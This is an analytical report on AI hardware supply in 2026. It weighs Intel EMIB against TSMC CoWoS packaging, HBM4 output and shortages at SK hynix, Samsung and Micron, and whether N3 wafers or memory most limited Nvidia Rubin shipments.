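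Amazon and Google are better placed than Nvidia to use EMIB, Intel's packaging method, soon, since Chiam and colleagues report that both had begun adopting it. *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (Liu, 2026) links EMIB to lower pressure on MediaTek, Google's partner on some TPUs. If Google packages more TPUs at Intel, more CoWoS capacity is left for Nvidia. Google still needs TSMC's N3 wafers, so EMIB could raise AI's share of N3 even as TSMC loses some packaging business.

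EMIB is unlikely to replace CoWoS during SemiAnalysis's forecast period. In September TrendForce predicted that CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS that, like EMIB, uses small silicon bridges, would remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028, according to I-Connect007.

### HBM4 supply in late 2026

HBM4 production increased quickly in 2026 but not enough to meet demand. SK hynix expected HBM4 to pass the previous version, HBM3E, in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. It said HBM4 yields were above plan and that M15X, its new factory in Cheongju, would reach full capacity by the end of the year, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

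Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters and reached 60% of its HBM sales, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM by the end of October, and customers were still asking for more.

Micron is harder to judge. Chiam and colleagues said in March that it was behind its rivals on HBM4. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin that month and had earned more than $1 billion from HBM4 by June. Fortune (2026) reports DRAM revenue of $31.3 billion for Micron's latest quarter alone, so HBM4 was still a small part of its business. Micron's reports of good yields don't show whether its chips met Nvidia's speed target.

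SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. That may overstate real demand, since a buyer who fears a shortage can ask all three memory makers for the same HBM. Memory makers also benefit when investors believe supply will stay tight.

Customers' design changes are more convincing. Some customers were asking for memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). SK hynix said these customers wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. The dies in 100 stacks of 12 layers are enough for 150 stacks of 8, but each shorter stack holds a third less memory if the dies are the same. SK hynix expected denser dies in HBM4E to make up much of the difference.

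SK hynix didn't name these customers. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, cites media reports that Nvidia had lowered its HBM4 speed requirement and begun mixing in 8-layer stacks. If these reports are true, Nvidia gave up some performance to get more memory, which fits Chiam and colleagues' argument that Nvidia's speed target was limiting supply.

Every stack needs its own base die, so making 150 short stacks instead of 100 tall ones takes 50% more base dies, as well as more assembly work. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4nm process, but TSMC makes some base dies on N3. A memory shortage could therefore slightly increase demand for N3 wafers outside SemiAnalysis's AI-related category.

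### Which part was scarcest, and when?

Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM were the main limits in 2025. N3 wafers probably became the tightest constraint in the first half of 2026, when Google, Amazon and Nvidia were all increasing production on the node. SemiAnalysis thought so in March, and cloud companies had told Wei in January that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. But HBM for the whole year was already sold out, so the evidence for this period is weaker than SemiAnalysis's confident wording suggests.

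By July packaging was at least close to being the limit, though Wei didn't say whether it or the wafer shortage was worse.

HBM looks like the scarcest part for Rubin from the autumn on. In November, Nomura cut its 2026 Rubin estimate by about 390,000 chips because of shortages that included memory. A company would also have reason to accept less memory in each stack if it expected to have enough dies and packaging for more GPUs than its HBM could supply, but little reason if it were mainly short of compute dies.

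Prices also suggest that memory is scarcer than N3 wafers, since memory prices rose far more. SK hynix's operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, compared with 59% at TSMC. These figures exaggerate the difference in scarcity, because TSMC rations wafers instead of raising prices sharply.

N3 wafers were still scarce in November. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported after a government meeting with TSMC executive 侯永清 that advanced-process capacity still fell short of demand. But extra wafers would have done little for Rubin shipments. Weak phone demand might have freed enough wafers for about 195,000 Rubins, only half the number Nomura had just cut from its estimate. The wafers would have been more useful for network switches or Vera CPUs, which need no HBM and still count as AI-related in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

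HBM may remain the tighter limit in 2027. According to 董, SK hynix expected cloud companies' capital spending to rise by more than 60% that year and the DRAM market, measured in bits, to grow by only about 25%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because higher prices account for some of the spending. Samsung doesn't expect relief in 2028 either, because factories that memory makers pay for in 2027 will take too long to build.

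A long HBM shortage could lower AI's share of N3, even though SemiAnalysis's 86% counts wafers, not finished accelerators. Nvidia can store compute dies for a few months while it waits for memory, but it has little reason to keep buying wafers it can't use. If it cut its N3 orders, TSMC could give the capacity to Apple.
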